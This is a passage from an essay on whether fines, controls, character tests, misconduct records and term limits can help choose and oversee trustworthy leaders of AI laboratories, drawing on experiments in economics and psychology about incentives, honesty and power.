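The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) reported the most famous example in *A Fine Is a Price*. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Late collection in the centres with the fine rose to about twice its earlier rate and settled there. When those centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents continued to come late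 just as often.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would react to repeated lateness and may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They may have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. Removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour during the weeks the researchers observed.

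A small fine for releasing an AI model without the required tests could go wrong for the same reasons. Executives might treat it as the price of an early release and conclude that the legislature did not consider the offence very serious. A veto is harder to misread this way because a company cannot pay to ignore it.

### The cost of distrust

A veto can still offend people. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond to control itself in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired volunteers as principals and agents. Each agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the decision free or impose a minimum transfer, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free to choose and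 only the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

When the principal could impose a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of about 12 if the principal imposed it and 25 if the principal did not. The averages were about 18 and 23 for a minimum of 10, and about 25 and 27 for a minimum of 20. Most principals left their agents free and earned more by doing so. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. When the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, which implied no distrust by the principal, agents gave more than when the principal imposed it.

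The weakest control did the most damage because it offended generous agents without getting much out of selfish ones. The illustrative model gives a similar result if a check makes good leaders less careful. A check that stops half of all attempts does more harm than good only if it raises e from 2 percent to more than about 6 percent. For a check that stops a fifth of attempts, an increase to just over 3 percent is enough. A weak check might therefore be worse than none, while a strong one would be worse only if it severely damaged good leaders' motives.

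Samuel Bowles (2016) collects many such findings in *The Moral Economy*. He argues that economists wrongly assumed that incentives and moral motives simply add up, so that a fine could only improve conduct. He cites the Boston fire department, which in December 2001 ended unlimited paid sick leave and began to deduct pay from anyone who took more than 15 sick days a year. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the previous year. Bowles takes this as a warning about Hume's maxim, because rules that treat everyone as a knave may lead people to act more selfishly.

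Bowles does not reject incentives. He contrasts the Haifa fine with Ireland's small tax on plastic shopping bags, introduced in 2002 after a publicity campaign. The tax reduced bag use by more than 90 percent within weeks. It supported a moral message that people had already heard, whereas the day-care centres introduced their fine without one. Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes had earlier surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes strengthened moral motives, although less often than they weakened them.

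### When controls do not backfire

Later experiments suggest that the damage from control is often small. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment with minimums of 5 and 10 points, using 476 participants in four samples. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the effect was mostly too small to cancel the benefit of control.

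Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found in *Legitimacy of Control* that control was more acceptable and did less damage when it was not aimed at one particular agent, and when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Both conditions are easy to meet in regulating dangerous technology. A law that requires every AI laboratory to pass an outside review before releasing a powerful model does not imply that any particular leader is dishonest. It also protects people's lives and property, which the laboratory has no right to risk.

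Field evidence is also fairly encouraging. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a fund-raising company whose telephone staff could earn bonuses by falsely claiming successful calls. The company secretly varied how many suspicious claims it appeared to detect. A significant share of the staff cheated more when they thought monitoring was weaker, while many others did not react. These two groups resemble the bad and good agents of the formal models, respectively. How people reacted was also related to how well they thought the company treated them, so their type was perhaps not entirely fixed.

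*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction, officials in some villages were told that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while in the others the chance was about 4 percent. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that engineers could not account for by about 8 percentage points. If the audits made anyone less honest, that effect was much smaller than the deterrent effect. But officials in the audited villages gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives, which was harder for the auditors to object to.

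The people in these studies were parents, volunteers, telephone staff and village officials, and executives may react differently. Most chief executives have dealt with auditors for years and are unlikely to take an outside review as a personal insult. If control crowds anything out at a technology company, it will probably be what good leaders now do voluntarily, such as inviting outside evaluators or reporting a worrying result that no rule covers. A law that listed ten compulsory tests could lead a company to run only those ten, much as some of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave little more than the minimum. Regulators could reduce this risk by also asking an open question, such as which of its findings the company considers most worrying, and by not punishing people for honest answers.

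## Whether character can be measured

A board can choose leaders for their character only if character is stable enough to predict how someone will behave in a new post, and if the board has evidence that a clever candidate can't easily fake. Some philosophers doubt that character is that stable. Most of the research suggests that it is, at least on average, but that it is very hard to say much about any one person.

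### The hurried seminarians

In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment on students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some were assigned the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have walked past him, and the others were assigned jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

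Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. Sixty-three percent of those with time to spare helped, compared with 45 percent of those on time and 10 percent of those who were late. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, and the students' answers to questions about their religious motives did not predict who would stop.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like this one to argue for situationism, the view that circumstances shape behaviour more than character does. Harman argued in 1999 that people habitually attribute an act to someone's character and overlook the circumstances, and that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Doris took a milder view in *Lack of Character* (2002). He thinks people have stable but narrow traits, so that someone may be honest in examinations but cheat at games. He drew on research from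 the 1920s by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child's behaviour in one kind of test poorly predicted their behaviour in another. The average correlation was about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

If Doris is right, a founder who has always been honest with her friends and investors might still mislead a regulator. Racing a rival company might also affect executives much as being late affected the students. A situationist would therefore spend less effort examining candidates and more changing leaders' circumstances, for example by removing bonuses for early releases.

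The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so they could not tell whether the ones who stopped were also more helpful on other days. The late students also had somebody waiting for them, and Darley and Batson thought many of them were torn between two obligations rather than simply callous. But that explanation is not very reassuring about technology leaders, because someone important is nearly always waiting for them.

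### Averages and single acts

The psychologist William Fleeson offered a more general reply in research published in 2001. He asked people to report several times a day, for a couple of weeks, how they were behaving, such as how talkative or hard-working they were. Each person's behavior varied greatly from hour to hour, but their average over one period was very close to their average over another. Traits therefore predicted averages well even though they predicted single moments badly.

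The children's low correlation of 0.23 is compatible with this. If any two acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts correlates with the average of k other acts at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between single acts is 0.23, the correlation between two averages of 20 acts each is about 0.86. Someone who has watched a person face 20 temptations should therefore be able to predict fairly well how that person will do over the next 20.

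But a board often cares about one decision, such as whether the chief executive will report the worst test result the company has ever had. On the same assumptions, the average of 20 past acts correlates with a single new act at only about 0.44, and no record, however long, could raise this above 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Character is therefore a good guide to how often a leader will mislead her board over a decade, but much less reliable for predicting whether she will do so in a single crucial decision.

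Other critics of situationism reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so experiments in which most people behave badly do not refute it. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level, but 14 refused to go that far. This is a fair defence of the theory of virtue, but it does not help a board decide whom to appoint.

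A character criterion for technology leaders can avoid most of this dispute by focusing on role virtues. If a leader is reliably candid with the people who oversee her, it matters little to the board whether she is honest at cards. Even Doris could accept that some people have candor that narrow. The best evidence of it would come from situations that resemble the post, but few candidates have held comparable power, and power may itself change them.

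### Two verdicts on integrity tests

Many employers give job applicants questionnaires known as integrity tests. Some include direct questions about past theft and attitudes to dishonesty, while others include questions about traits thought to accompany honesty, such as dependability. Researchers judge these tests by how strongly the scores correlate with how employees later behave.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) estimated a correlation with job performance of only 0.15.

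The difference between a correlation of 0.41 and one of 0.15 is big in practice. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores in the top half on a test with the higher correlation has about a 63 percent chance of being in the top half for performance. With the lower correlation, the chance is about 55 percent, not much better than a coin toss.

The two teams counted different studies. Van Iddekinge and colleagues used 104 that met professional standards for validating tests and measured the behaviour of individual workers. In their reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), they reported that only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met those criteria. The correlation between integrity tests and job performance was also higher in studies by companies that publish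 the tests (0.27) than in other studies (0.12).

Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran, who wrote the 1993 analysis, were not persuaded. Their reply, *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), objects that their critics used only part of the available data and often counted scales that were not integrity tests. Both sides may have a point, though strict criteria can exclude useful evidence and irrelevant scales would pull the average down. Several test publishers also replied. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) emphasises that even the new analysis confirmed a meaningful relationship between the tests and misconduct at work. The publishers had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were right.

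For a character criterion, misconduct matters more than job performance, but the correlation between test scores and misconduct depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 when employees reported their own, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 when it came from the employer's records. The self-reported figure is probably higher partly because the same person takes the test and reports the misconduct. Frank employees admit to both bad attitudes and bad acts and liars deny both, so the test seems to work well even if it mostly measures frankness. But employers never find out about much of the theft and cheating, so the correlation with their records is misleadingly low.

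The true figure is probably between these. But the lower ones are a better guide for choosing a chief executive, because the board wants to know what she would do, not what she would admit to. The 1993 analysis covered misconduct such as theft, disciplinary problems and absenteeism, which have little in common with hiding a dangerous test result from a regulator.

### What a bad record predicts

Records of past misconduct are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and the largest body of evidence about them comes from finance. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) studied all of the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted as misconduct only matters that had gone against the adviser, such as criminal convictions, regulators' final decisions and customer complaints that ended in a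 payment.

In an average year, 0.60 percent of advisers had new misconduct on their records. Advisers with an earlier offence were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend than other advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. Egan and colleagues describe them as five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The chance of another offence was 11 percent in the first year after an offence, about 4 percent in the fifth and 1.5 percent in the ninth, which was still above the average. Some of the first-year figure may come from single offences that produced several entries, but this is less likely to explain the ninth-year figure.

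Luck cannot explain this pattern. Among currently registered advisers with a record of misconduct, 27 percent had offended more than once, whereas Egan and colleagues calculated that about 2 percent would have if misconduct were random. The pattern is also hard for situationists to explain, because advisers in the same office work under fairly similar conditions. However, their clients may differ, and an adviser whose clients are easy to cheat faces more temptation.

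Still, a bad record does not reliably predict new offences. In a typical year, about 97 percent of advisers with a past offence do not commit another. Advisers without a record are so numerous that they appear to commit roughly two-thirds of all new offences, so even a complete ban on past offenders would prevent only about a third.

The records were public, but many employers did not act on them. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year, usually at firms that already employed more offenders. A company that wants an aggressive chief executive might also overlook a candidate's record of misconduct, or even like it. This is a good reason to let a regulator, and not only the hiring company, apply the character criterion.

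### Speeding tickets, yachts and affairs

Thompson called it an empirical question whether private misconduct predicts professional misconduct, and there is now some evidence that it does.

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, examined the legal records of chief executives and chief financial officers. The offences ranged from traffic violations to drug charges, drunk driving and domestic violence. Executives with a record were more likely to be named in US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement actions for fraudulent accounts. Their firms were no more likely to make honest accounting errors, and their colleagues were no more likely to be named for fraud, which suggests the problem lay with the executives themselves.

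One study found that when executives owned expensive cars, boats and houses, other insiders at their firms were more likely to commit fraud, though the executives themselves were not. The firms also made more accounting errors, and both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed. A leader can apparently do harm by running a lax company, even if she is honest. A board shouldn't reject a candidate for laboratory director because she owns expensive things, but it could check whether errors and complaints rose under her at her last company.

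Background checks are expensive, so these samples were small, and they contained a much higher share of fraudulent firms than the economy does. They also included only misconduct that the authorities had detected. The results therefore show that the groups differ, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a particular executive with a speeding ticket is to commit fraud.

Marital infidelity is harder to study because people hide it. In 2015, however, hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the site's paying customers to four groups of professionals:

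- Among 960 male Chicago police officers with substantial complaints against them, 2.9 percent had paid to use the site, compared with 1.3 percent of similar officers with few or no complaints.
- Among 1,319 male financial advisers with recent misconduct, 3.3 percent had paid, compared with 1.4 percent of similar advisers without any.
- Among 613 defendants in securities fraud and insider trading cases, 4.1 percent had paid, compared with 2.3 percent of similar financial advisers.
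- Among large public companies, those whose chief executive or chief financial officer had paid were about twice as likely to face a shareholder lawsuit or restate their accounts in a given year. The average risk was 5.6 percent, and it was 5.6 percentage points higher at these companies.

Griffin and colleagues think their results count against the view that ethics depends mostly on the situation. The results make it hard to believe that people's conduct at home has nothing to do with their conduct at work. But the measure would be almost useless for choosing leaders. About 97 percent of the police officers with complaints had never paid for the site, so a check for paying customers would have missed them. Only 95 of the 5,451 chief executives and chief financial officers in the study had paid, so the result for executives depends on a small number of people. Lawsuits and restatements don't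 prove that the executive did anything wrong.

An adviser's professional record predicted misconduct better than his use of the infidelity website did. Past offenders were about five times as likely to commit misconduct, while paying customers of the site were only about twice as likely. The researchers could study infidelity only because someone had stolen the site's data. A regulator who wanted such evidence about every candidate would have to spy on candidates' marriages, and would learn less than it could from their former employers.

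### Screening for the worst

Keeping out the few people who would be most dangerous may be more important than testing for virtue. Althaus and Baumann focus on the dark traits: psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). They want researchers to develop measures of these traits that people cannot easily game, so that companies and governments could use them when choosing leaders.

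Althaus and Baumann argue that existing tests are likely to miss the people who matter most. Nearly all are interviews or questionnaires, so an intelligent candidate can pass by lying. Psychologists have also learned about psychopathy largely from people who were caught and imprisoned. A widely used checklist adds points for impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals to points for cruelty and manipulation, so a cruel person with good self-control would get a lower total score than a cruel and impulsive one. Althaus and Baumann think the person with self-control is probably more dangerous.

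Althaus and Baumann suggest asking former associates, hiring private investigators and, eventually, measuring the brain. A scan might reveal, for instance, that someone feels pleasure or no distress watching others suffer. But researchers would first need to learn what to look for from known examples, and the obvious ones are diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who have escaped diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that measuring the brain this way would probably need substantial scientific progress.

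Some later work estimates how common these traits are. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of the general population were psychopathic. The figure was 1.2 percent when they used the checklist, which gives heavy weight to criminal behaviour, and 12.9 percent in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. These numbers depend so much on the method that none of them is a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous people among candidates to run an AI company.

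Other researchers have looked for better methods, such as measuring how people's pupils or startle reflexes respond to distressing pictures. Combining several such measures might work better if they fail for different reasons. But measures that are harder to fake also tend to be less accurate for individuals, and so far none is good enough to screen leaders.

Police forces use covert integrity tests, in which an officer faces a staged temptation without knowing it is staged. A board could similarly arrange for an alarming but false test result to reach the chief executive, and see whether she passes it on. Her response would be very hard to fake, but the board would observe only one act, which is a weak guide to the next. The test could also do serious damage if she found out and took it as a sign of distrust.

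Althaus and Baumann acknowledge dangers in their proposal. A government could falsely label its opponents as psychopaths. Testing for traits that people cannot change might be unfair discrimination, although employers already select for intelligence, which people also cannot change much. If such tests became normal for leaders, employers might start using them for everyone.

Political abuse seems to me the most serious danger, and brain scans would make it worse. Someone accused of hiding a fault from inspectors can defend herself with documents and witnesses, but she has hardly any way to disprove a diagnosis of psychopathy based on a brain scan.

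### What a positive result means

Althaus and Baumann also accept that no test would be perfect. When dangerous people are rare, even a good test is wrong about most of the people it flags. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates when a test detects 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It compares a group in which 2 percent are dangerous with one in which 10 percent are.

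| | 2% dangerous | 10% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates flagged | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless candidates flagged | 98 of 980 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance that a flagged candidate is dangerous | 14% | 47% |
| Chance that a cleared candidate is dangerous | 0.5% | 2.4% |

In general, if b is the share of candidates who are dangerous, d the share of those whom the test detects, and f the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged candidate is dangerous is

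bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When few candidates are harmful, a character test's false alarms far outnumber its correct ones because there are so many harmless candidates to misjudge. Assuming 80 percent accuracy for such a test is also very optimistic, since integrity tests predict misconduct only weakly.

A board with many equally good candidates could reasonably reject everyone the test flagged. It would lose very little, nobody has a right to run an AI laboratory, and a 14 percent chance of putting a dangerous person in charge of a dangerous technology is arguably far too high. This argument is much weaker for a law that bars people from a profession or removes them from a post they already hold, because about six in seven of the people it punished would be harmless.

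A positive result does justify further inquiry, since the candidate is now seven times as likely to be dangerous as before. Investigators could speak to more of her former colleagues, and the company could require a second signature for her decisions in the meantime. If the inquiry is as accurate as the test and its errors are independent of the test's, about 57 percent of the candidates who fail both would be dangerous. That is much better than 14 percent, but still a poor basis for ruining anyone's career without specific evidence of misconduct. More than a third of the dangerous candidates would pass either the test or the inquiry. In reality the errors would not be independent, because someone who can charm a psychologist can probably charm an investigator.

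Faking can make a test worse than useless. If dangerous candidates lied so well that the test flagged only 5 percent of them, but 10 percent of the harmless ones, a cleared candidate's chance of being dangerous would rise from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. The increase is tiny, but the board would probably think she was safer and might watch her less closely.

### How candidates can game the evidence

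Questionnaires are the easiest evidence to game, because the candidate can usually guess which answer the board wants. Companies would also soon sell coaching for any test used to decide who could run an AI laboratory. Questionnaires are more useful for anonymous research, where people have less reason to lie.

A record of past conduct takes more effort to game, but a rich executive can settle a complaint privately before any authority rules on it and pay the other side to keep quiet. She can also let a subordinate sign a false report, or resign just before an inquiry begins. The patient, self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann fear most may have no recorded offences, so a clean record proves little. A proven offence is better evidence, especially if it involved deceiving an overseer, and the candidate can at least dispute the facts.

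Former colleagues may know things that were never recorded, as the memos that senior people at OpenAI wrote about Altman suggest. Candidates for top-secret clearance in the United States already have to accept interviews with their former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. But a manipulative person may have charmed many of her colleagues, and she could bribe or threaten others. Witnesses can also mislead interviewers for their own ends, such as a rival who wants her job or someone she rightly dismissed who wants revenge.

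Investigators can choose the witnesses themselves instead of accepting a list from the candidate. They should include people who worked under her, because someone who wants to rise has more reason to charm her superiors than her assistants. They can also ask about particular events instead of asking whether she is honest. They can check the answer to "When did she learn that the test had failed, and when did she tell the board?" against emails and other people's accounts. If five former employees who do not know each other describe the same kind of deception, spite is a much less likely explanation than if only one does.

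A company can also start collecting better evidence long before it needs a new chief executive. Someone outside each senior manager's chain of command could log when she learned of a serious problem and when she reported it. After some years the company would have dozens of observations of the trait it cares about, in roughly the right circumstances, and evidence of this kind predicts average behavior well. An ambitious manager might report everything promptly only because of the log, but the company would still benefit from her prompt reports.

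## What power does to character, and who seeks it

A manager may report every problem promptly for ten years and then stop once nobody can dismiss her. Power may have changed her, or she may have behaved well only because she wanted the top job. Both explanations make a character test at entry less useful, but they call for different remedies. Shorter terms help much more if power corrupts good people than if the job keeps attracting bad ones, since each bad leader who departs makes room for another like them.

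### Acton's presumption

The best-known remark about power and character, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," comes from a private letter that the Catholic historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton in April 1887, the first in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton thought Creighton's history of the papacy was far too kind to the popes who set up the Inquisition. As Acton understood him, Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton replied that any presumption should count against people in power, and more heavily the more power they had. He also wrote that great men are almost always bad men.

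Acton thought historians had to judge rulers more strictly, partly because the law seldom reaches them. A board that excuses a chief executive's lies because of her achievements makes the mistake that Acton saw in Creighton.

Acton's examples do not show that power corrupted the rulers he named. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. Ruling may have made them ruthless, or ruthless people may be better at winning and keeping thrones. Researchers would have to assign power at random to isolate its effect.

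### Leaders chosen at random

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) studied business students in Switzerland. In their first experiment, they randomly picked 162 of 478 students as leaders and let each leader decide once how to divide some money. A leader with one follower could change nothing, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180 in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader took extra points at the followers' expense.

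| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted 15 rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do and told them the result. Only about 3 percent favoured taking money at the followers' expense. Every leader began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth option. Among leaders who had earlier rejected taking the money, 47 percent of those with little power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power.

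The leaders had completed a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Those who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of extra power. A sample of this size could miss a modest protective effect. Still, a board that appoints an honest candidate should not expect her to behave as well as she did in a smaller job.

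Extra power had more than twice the effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low. Testosterone would make a poor criterion for office, because the men had on average more than five times as much of it as the women, so nearly everyone excluded would be a man.

### Better opportunities or worse people?

A leader can take more money when more is on offer without a change of character. With one follower, a selfish leader gained 50 points and the follower lost 60. With three followers and the fourth option, the leader gained 150 and each follower still lost 60. Someone with the same values in both cases might refuse the smaller gain and accept the larger one.

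The leaders who had three followers but no fourth option are harder to explain this way, because they could still gain only 50 points. But the loss was now 20 points for each of three people, and Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that spreading it may have made it feel less harmful. They compare this with politicians who steal a little from every taxpayer. A chief executive who releases an AI model too early may add a tiny risk to each of billions of lives.

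Other researchers have looked for changes in how leaders think. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found that leaders with more followers relied less on principle when they reasoned about moral questions. Mead et al. (2018) found that power increased feelings of entitlement and readiness to exploit others among people with high testosterone. These findings are closer to evidence of a change in character, but they come from brief experiments, which cannot show how long the change lasts. A company can restore good conduct by taking away some of a leader's power if she behaves badly mainly because she has the opportunity, but it may have to remove her if years of power have changed her character.

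DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes how they asked 102 undergraduates to rate how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous were to their sense of self. Some students then wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

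Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of how strong their moral identity was. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. DeCelles and colleagues think that feeling powerful made students with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of the decision and made the others less aware. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), similarly suggest that power gives people more freedom to express themselves, so its effects may depend on who holds it.

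The two experiments may be compatible. Bendahan's leaders gained new ways to enrich themselves, whereas DeCelles's students only remembered having power and faced the same choice as everyone else. Feeling powerful might strengthen the values a person already has, while a better opportunity to profit tempts nearly everybody. DeCelles's more hopeful result may also be partly luck, since it depends on comparing small groups within a sample of 102. Even if it is right, a board could not easily use it, because any candidate can say that fairness is central to who she is.

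### Findings that did not hold up

Studies of power have a mixed record when other scientists repeat them. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. The poses made people feel more powerful but had no detectable effect on hormones or risk-taking.

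Bendahan and colleagues had cited two other findings that later studies cast doubt on. The first was that recalling having power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project, which tested about 3,000 people in 2016, found practically no such effect. The second was that people of higher social class behave less ethically, for example by cutting off other drivers. Minah Jung and colleagues repeated the traffic studies in 2023 and did not find this pattern.

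*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments suggesting that powerful people condemn cheating more but cheat more themselves, and that the pattern reverses when people think their power is illegitimate. Diederik Stapel, a co-author, fabricated data in dozens of other papers. Lammers has said that the investigating committee cleared this one, but it would be unwise to rely on it without an independent replication.

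Even the famous Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners, is weak evidence of what power does to character. Recordings that came to light later show the experimenters encouraging the guards to be tough.

Bendahan's experiments are stronger than most of this work because they gave people real power over real money, and found an effect of power twice. But the leaders were students about 21 years old who earned an average of $59 in the longer experiment, and they acted anonymously, with no risk of being caught or punished. Most chief executives have to think about auditors, journalists and courts, which should make them behave better than the students did. But chief executives also have years to get used to power, and can surround themselves with people who depend on them. The experiments are probably most informative about leaders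 whom nobody can inspect or dismiss. Even then, the students received their power by chance, whereas most chief executives worked hard to get it.

### Reluctant rulers

Plato thought wanting power was a bad sign. In *The Republic* (347), Socrates says that good people will not rule for money or honour, so they need a penalty for refusing. The worst penalty is to be ruled by somebody worse than themselves. He suggests that in a city of good people, citizens would compete to avoid office as eagerly as people now compete to get it.

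He returns to the subject later (520), after describing how philosophers escape from a cave of illusions into the light. They must go back down and govern because they owe the city for their education. Socrates says that a city is governed best when its rulers are least eager to rule. He wants rulers who have a better life than ruling open to them, since people who seek office for the good things their own lives lack will fight over it.

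This argument depends on what people hope to get from office. How keen they look is a poor guide to that, because anyone can feign reluctance. Julius Caesar publicly refused a crown when he already held nearly all the power in Rome. Fear of a worse ruler is just as hard to interpret. Amodei's reported belief that he must build powerful AI before reckless people do is very close to the motive Plato gives his good rulers, but an ambitious person would give the same reason. It would be better evidence if a candidate had once given up power she could have kept, as George Washington did when he resigned his military command in 1783.

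Candidates may also be least reliable just before they get the job. According to *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, lower power makes people tell more lies to promote themselves.

### Cheats in Bangalore and Copenhagen

To learn whether a job attracts dishonest people, researchers need to test people before they take it. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, did this with 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and received half a rupee for every point. A very high total suggested that a student had lied but couldn't prove it. About 34 percent of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach only about 1 percent of the time.

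Students who reported above-median dice totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. To check whether the totals predicted real misconduct, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets. Nurses with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be missing from work when inspectors made surprise visits. Nurses who had worked for the government longer also reported higher totals, which may be because the job made them less honest or because more honest nurses had left.

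Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse in Denmark. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen to guess 40 rolls of a die on a screen. The students reported each guess only after they had seen the result, and earned 2 kroner for each correct one. An honest student would be right about 6.7 times. If a student claimed Y correct guesses, the researchers estimated how often that student cheated as

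6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for other students.

A model from Hanna and Wang's paper helps explain the difference. Leaving aside the cost of the entrance examination, a person will seek government work if

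k + g(P, C) > f(A)

Here k is the government salary, f(A) is what someone of ability A could earn in a private company, and g is the extra benefit that person gets from serving the public (P) and from cheating (C). Where officials have many opportunities for corruption, the job is worth more to a cheat. Danish officials have fewer opportunities, and graduates who join the government start on about 5,000 kroner a month less than in the private sector, so the job appeals mainly to people who value the work itself.

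Barfort and colleagues found that honest students gave more to charity and cared less about wages, and that these two differences accounted for about 30 percent of the link between honesty and wanting a public job. They also asked students which sector they would choose at various hypothetical salaries. As public pay rose, more of the cheats chose public jobs. Once those jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than private ones, the students who chose them were less honest than those who chose private jobs. But the researchers could not test whether low corruption itself puts cheats off, so that part of the explanation remains a plausible guess.

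If the explanation is right, the top jobs in AI are likely to attract some of the wrong people, because they offer enormous wealth and secrecy makes misconduct easier to hide. Lower pay would put off people who mainly want money but not those who want power, who might then face fewer competitors. Plato's claim about eager rulers remains largely untested, because neither team measured the desire for power, and wanting a job in a ministry is very different from wanting to run the company that builds the world's most powerful technology.

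### Reviews and term limits

If leaders change in office, evidence about their character goes out of date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of new leaders are good and that 3 percent of the good ones turn bad each year. If leaders are tested only at entry, only about 70 percent of those who have served for ten years will still be good. If a review every two years also catches half of the bad leaders, and the board replaces them with new ones, the share of good leaders never falls below about 88 percent. In this example, even a mediocre review helps because the board repeats it.

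Where expertise is scarce, the people best able to review a leader may work for her rivals or hope to work for her. A company can partly avoid this problem by reviewing her conduct separately from her science, because checking how promptly she reported a failed test, for example, takes little technical knowledge. Reviewers also need protection from the leader, whose influence over their careers usually grows the longer she stays.

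A term limit works even if nobody notices that the leader's character has changed. In the same example, a four-year limit with no reviews would keep the share of good leaders at about 84 percent or higher. But 84 of every 100 leaders forced out at the end of their terms would still be good, and some would be very hard to replace. A leader in her last year might also rush out a risky model to get the credit for it, or stop trying, as some of the governors Aruoba and colleagues studied did.

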